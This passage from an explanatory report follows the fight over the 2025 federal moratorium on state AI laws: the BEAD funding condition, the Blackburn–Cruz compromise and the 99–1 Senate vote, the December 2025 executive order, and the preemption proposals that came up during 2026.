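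If Cruz was right that only the new money was at risk, the offer was not coercive, because a state could easily turn down its small share. If the older grants were also at risk, the arrangement looked more like *NFIB*. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell calculated that the new money equalled 1.2% of the original fund and warned that Utah could lose a $317 million grant. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded that a state that took any new money could lose its entire grant if it broke the moratorium, even unintentionally.

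The amounts were much smaller than in *NFIB*, though. Medicaid money made up about 10% of an average state's budget, according to the National Health Law Program, a health advocacy group. Utah's grant was a single award worth roughly 1% of one year's state budget. Roberts did not set a threshold for coercion, so a state could still have argued it, but lack of clarity would probably have been its better argument.

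All of this assumes the moratorium worked only as a funding condition. If its flat prohibition also bound states that took no money, Congress would have had to rely on its commerce power, and the limits in *Murphy* would have applied.

The associations' complaint about rural communities did not depend on any of these tests, since a condition can be constitutional and still be unfair.

### Would vague terms have led to litigation?

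NCSL predicted that the moratorium's vague terms would lead to lawsuits. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, partly agreed. They acknowledged that the text did not define "regulating" and that unclear wording, including "comparable functions", could end up in court. They expected judges to resolve some doubts in the states' favour, because courts often presume that Congress does not intend to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly says so. But they noted that lawyers disagree about whether this presumption applies when a federal law expressly preempts state law.

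The moratorium might have led to long disputes over its scope, as the airline law did. That law bars state laws on only three subjects in one industry, yet the Supreme Court had to decide how far it reached, and read it broadly enough to block much state consumer protection enforcement against airlines. In August 2022, 44 years after the law passed, 38 state attorneys general were still asking Congress to let them enforce consumer law against airlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023). The moratorium covered every industry that uses AI or scoring formulas. It explicitly exempted generally applicable laws, but parties would have fought over what that exemption meant.

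Private companies could probably have started many of these cases. Bullock and Arnold point out that courts have let private parties sue under the airline law to stop states from enforcing preempted rules, and they expected courts to allow such suits under the moratorium too. Courts might then have disagreed about similar laws, leaving companies with some of the uncertainty that the moratorium's supporters wanted to remove.

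### A federal floor or a federal ceiling?

A federal law can set a floor, a ceiling or both. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. A ceiling is a limit on how far states may go. Federal safety standards for many medicines and medical devices are both, because they set a minimum and displace different state requirements. The moratorium would have set a very low ceiling on state AI laws without adding a new federal floor.

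NCSL objected to the ceiling but accepted a floor, the federal baseline Tabin had described in Vermont. A floor would address the worry about a regulatory gap and still let states experiment. It would not satisfy the Chamber's coalition, because states could still pass different rules above the minimum, and a company selling one national product would have to meet the strictest of them.

The six associations objected to all future preemption, including federal floors (minimum standards that states can exceed) as well as ceilings (limits on stricter state rules). This left them with no position on a law that combined strong national rules with a ceiling. Such a law would address both the patchwork of state laws and most of the regulatory gap. NCSL would still have had a reason to oppose it, because a state that found the national rules too weak could not have added its own.

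## Why did the Senate vote 99–1, and did that settle the matter?

On Friday 27 June 2025 the moratorium looked likely to become law. The parliamentarian had just confirmed that it could stay in the bill, so its opponents could no longer rely on the Byrd rule and needed a majority for an amendment to delete it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and a tied vote defeats an amendment, so even if every Democrat supported deletion, at least four Republicans would have to join them. Winning over that many was difficult. In the same series of votes, three Republicans backed a Democratic attempt to delete a school voucher programme, and it failed 50 to 50, according to the Congressional Record (2025).

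Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republicans who objected. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians and others from AI imitations of their voices. On 18 June she had joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington state at an online event about the moratorium's dangers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She and Cruz negotiated a softer version of the moratorium, agreeing on it on 29 June, News From The States reported.

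### The five-year compromise

The Congressional Record prints the whole compromise, which was amendment No. 2602. It made two main changes to the ten-year moratorium:

- The ban would last five years.
- States could go on enforcing several named kinds of general law, including laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

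Cruz had already revised the ten-year text so that the ban applied only to states that accepted some of the new $500 million, and the compromise kept that limit. The compromise also avoided the problem with the stray "and" in the House text by exempting state laws that either promoted AI or put no special requirement on it, as long as any fees were reasonable.

The amendment still did not stop NTIA from cancelling a state's older broadband grant if the state took the new money and then broke the ban. It was also still unclear about cities and counties. It covered any state "or political subdivision thereof" that received the new money, so a city that received none could have argued that it could still enforce its own AI rules even if its state had accepted the money.

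Most of the criticism concerned the requirement that laws on the protected list deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A coalition of over 130 groups replied that many recent laws burden AI by design, because legislators wrote them to address problems AI had created. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought even the ELVIS Act would not qualify. Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

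This objection was serious because a ban on cloning singers' voices falls mostly on AI companies, since hardly anyone else clones voices. A judge might have reasoned that Congress would not list such laws as protected and then remove the protection, but an AI company would have had an arguable case. Some critics overstated the problem, though. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told CIO Dive that the clause would effectively undermine every state consumer protection law, but an ordinary fraud statute would probably have passed the test because it burdens an AI company no more than it burdens a car dealer.

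Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, complained that the two senators had written the deal's new language without consulting the group and released it late at night. NCSL repeated its opposition to the moratorium and urged all senators to reject it.

### How the deal collapsed

On Monday 30 June Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to delete the moratorium. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, told senators in a letter that it would count the vote in its ratings of them (Venzke, 2025). The amendment still had no Republican sponsor.

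Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening, less than 24 hours after agreeing to it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said the new language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress could not block state protections until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation", such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. She then offered amendment No. 2814, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Its entire text was "Strike section 40012", the section that contained the moratorium and the $500 million.

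The Senate debated the moratorium early on Tuesday 1 July, though the Congressional Record prints the debate under 30 June because the sitting ran past midnight. Cruz told senators that the compromise had been "set to pass" a few hours earlier and that President Trump had called it a terrific agreement. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the head of a teachers' union. PBS noted that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

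Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He said many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against the amendment.

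The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's text, and the bill became law on 4 July without the moratorium.

### Did the joint letter change any votes?

NASCIO later gave the associations some of the credit. In a letter to congressional leaders in November 2025, NASCIO (2025) recalled that it had joined other state and local associations in calling the moratorium an overreach, and wrote, "Congress agreed and the language was withdrawn." There is little public evidence, however, that Congress removed the moratorium because the associations had asked it to.

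The six associations wrote against the ten-year version three days before the compromise existed. Some of their objections still applied to the compromise, especially the one to tying any federal money to a ban. But they could not have addressed its shorter ban, list of protected laws or burden test, the provisions senators and campaigners argued about in the final two days. In its published list of organisations opposed to the compromise, Cantwell's office quoted NCSL but none of the six.

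Neither senator who spoke on the amendments that night mentioned the joint letter. Blackburn said she regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect "our Governors, our legislators, State legislators, our attorneys general", and mentioned worried members of the House. She did not mention the counties, mayors or city managers that most of the six associations represent. In a statement after the vote, Cantwell credited the 17 Republican governors, the 40 attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. She did not name any of the letter's signatories.

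The governors probably had more influence on Republican senators. Venzke's letter lists their states, and 32 of the 53 Republican senators came from them, including Blackburn and the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota. Any of those senators who defended the moratorium would have publicly contradicted a governor of their own party.

Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents of the moratorium valued their own states' AI rules and disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk. The associations had made both points, but so had several other groups, some of them weeks earlier. The associations may also have lobbied senators privately, but on the public evidence, their joint letter came late in the campaign, and governors, attorneys general and children's groups did more to win it.

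### Why the margin was misleading

Cruz voted with the majority in the 99–1 vote, even though he had written the Senate's version of the moratorium and went on promoting the idea afterwards. The count therefore doesn't show that almost every senator objected to blocking state AI laws.

Alvarez (2025), in the Center for American Progress report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, attributes the defeat to how Cruz drafted the moratorium. To get through the Byrd rule, he tied a national policy to a broadband fund, and his vague wording made the ban broader than he admitted in public. On this account, the moratorium did not fail because nearly all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. This explanation is easier to believe because the Center had campaigned against the moratorium and had reason to present the vote as a rejection of the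 whole idea.

The moratorium's drafting only partly explains the vote. The broadband dispute arose because the moratorium went through reconciliation, but the Republicans who wanted to keep their states' AI laws would also have objected to a cleanly drafted ban. The Senate's failure to pass its own rules mattered too. Blackburn told the chamber that it had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology" and that the states had acted instead.

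After Blackburn abandoned the compromise, Cruz withdrew it and stopped defending the moratorium. The majority was so large because senators who supported the moratorium then had nothing to gain from a recorded vote to keep it, and they had something to lose, especially if their governor had signed the letter. Republican leaders also wanted to finish the bill before the 4 July holiday and had few votes to spare, as the bill passed only 51 to 50.

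Nobody knows how the Senate would have voted if the deal had held. Cruz said that it "would have passed easily", but he had an interest in saying so, and Axios reported that the moratorium had struggled to find enough support. Still, a close vote was plausible, and a narrow win for Cruz would not have been surprising. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal protections, which is different from objecting to preemption itself. Cantwell said after the vote that the result would allow Congress to work on a national AI framework.

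### The defence bill and the executive order

The associations' second request was that Congress oppose any future preemption. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence policy bill to which sponsors often try to attach unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. The next day, Trump argued on social media for overriding state AI laws, according to Alvarez.

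The defence bill is not a reconciliation bill, so Cruz's awkward link to broadband money would have been unnecessary. But the bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats. Alvarez expected almost any later attempt to need them too.

State officials responded quickly. NCSL's president, Marcus Evans, and president-elect, Barry Usher, called for "partnership, not preemption" in a statement published in MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General announced that 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. NASCIO urged Congress to keep preemption out of the defence bill "or any other legislative vehicle".

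Supporters had presented the new proposal as a way to protect children online. NASCIO answered that 45 states already had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited images of child sexual abuse, the kind of evidence the joint letter had lacked. In early December, House and Senate negotiators released the final text of the defence bill, which did not include preemption.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny those states any BEAD money left over after they had paid for their networks. This revived a version of the link between AI laws and broadband grants that the Senate had deleted five months earlier.

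An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it can make keeping the law more expensive and risky. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), Cantwell said the order threatened states "with lawsuits and funding cuts" for protecting their residents, and she again called for a bipartisan national framework.

NASCIO had opposed any such order and repeated that Congress had agreed with the associations about the moratorium. On 19 December, NASCIO, NCSL, CSG, NLC and USCM responded with a joint statement. NCSL had not signed the June letter, while NACo and ICMA had signed it but did not join the December statement.

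### Narrower proposals in 2026

The executive order also told White House officials to draft recommendations for a federal law, and they published these in March 2026. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* sets out what they wanted Congress to preempt. States would lose the power to:

- regulate the development of AI;
- put undue burdens on lawful uses of AI;
- penalise developers when other people use their models to break the law.

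Under the framework, states would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning and over their own purchase and use of AI, which the House moratorium had left in doubt. Unlike the moratorium, the framework included some federal protections, such as safeguards against the sexual exploitation of children. But it opposed creating a new federal body to make rules for AI, and it again gave a central role to the phrase "undue burden", which would have caused much the same arguments in court as it would have under the Cruz–Blackburn compromise.

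In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft is much narrower than the moratorium, which also covered how employers, landlords and insurers use AI. It is closer to the kind of preemption that the patchwork argument best supports.

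Trahan's involvement also showed that some Democrats would accept preemption as part of a wider bill. The draft met opposition from the start. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On 16 June, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. Moore's office said in *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) that the draft would stop states from writing or enforcing laws on the development of any AI model. The year before, 260 legislators had signed a similar appeal against a far broader ban, so narrowing the proposal had not won over many of its critics in the states.

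### Where preemption stood in early December 2026

The governors' association, which had taken no public side in June 2025, became more active in the autumn of 2026. Its chair, Maryland Democrat Wes Moore, set up a bipartisan group of governors to work on AI, with Indiana Republican Mike Braun as his partner. Moore argued that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). In the previous month, governors in five states had issued executive orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI.

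The group published its recommendations on 22 November, and the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) lists clearer state and federal roles among their aims. According to Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026), the governors want a federal framework for national risks, while states protect consumers, workers and children. The six associations' joint letter had asked Congress to leave all state and local power over AI alone, whereas the governors proposed to divide the work by subject. Such a division could fit with a federal law on the most advanced models, although governors and Congress might well disagree about which risks are national.

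By early December Congress had not passed any general preemption of state AI laws, and states could still enforce them. The Trump administration was still trying to limit them by other means. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency has the power to erase a state's AI laws.

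Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A bill to create one would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
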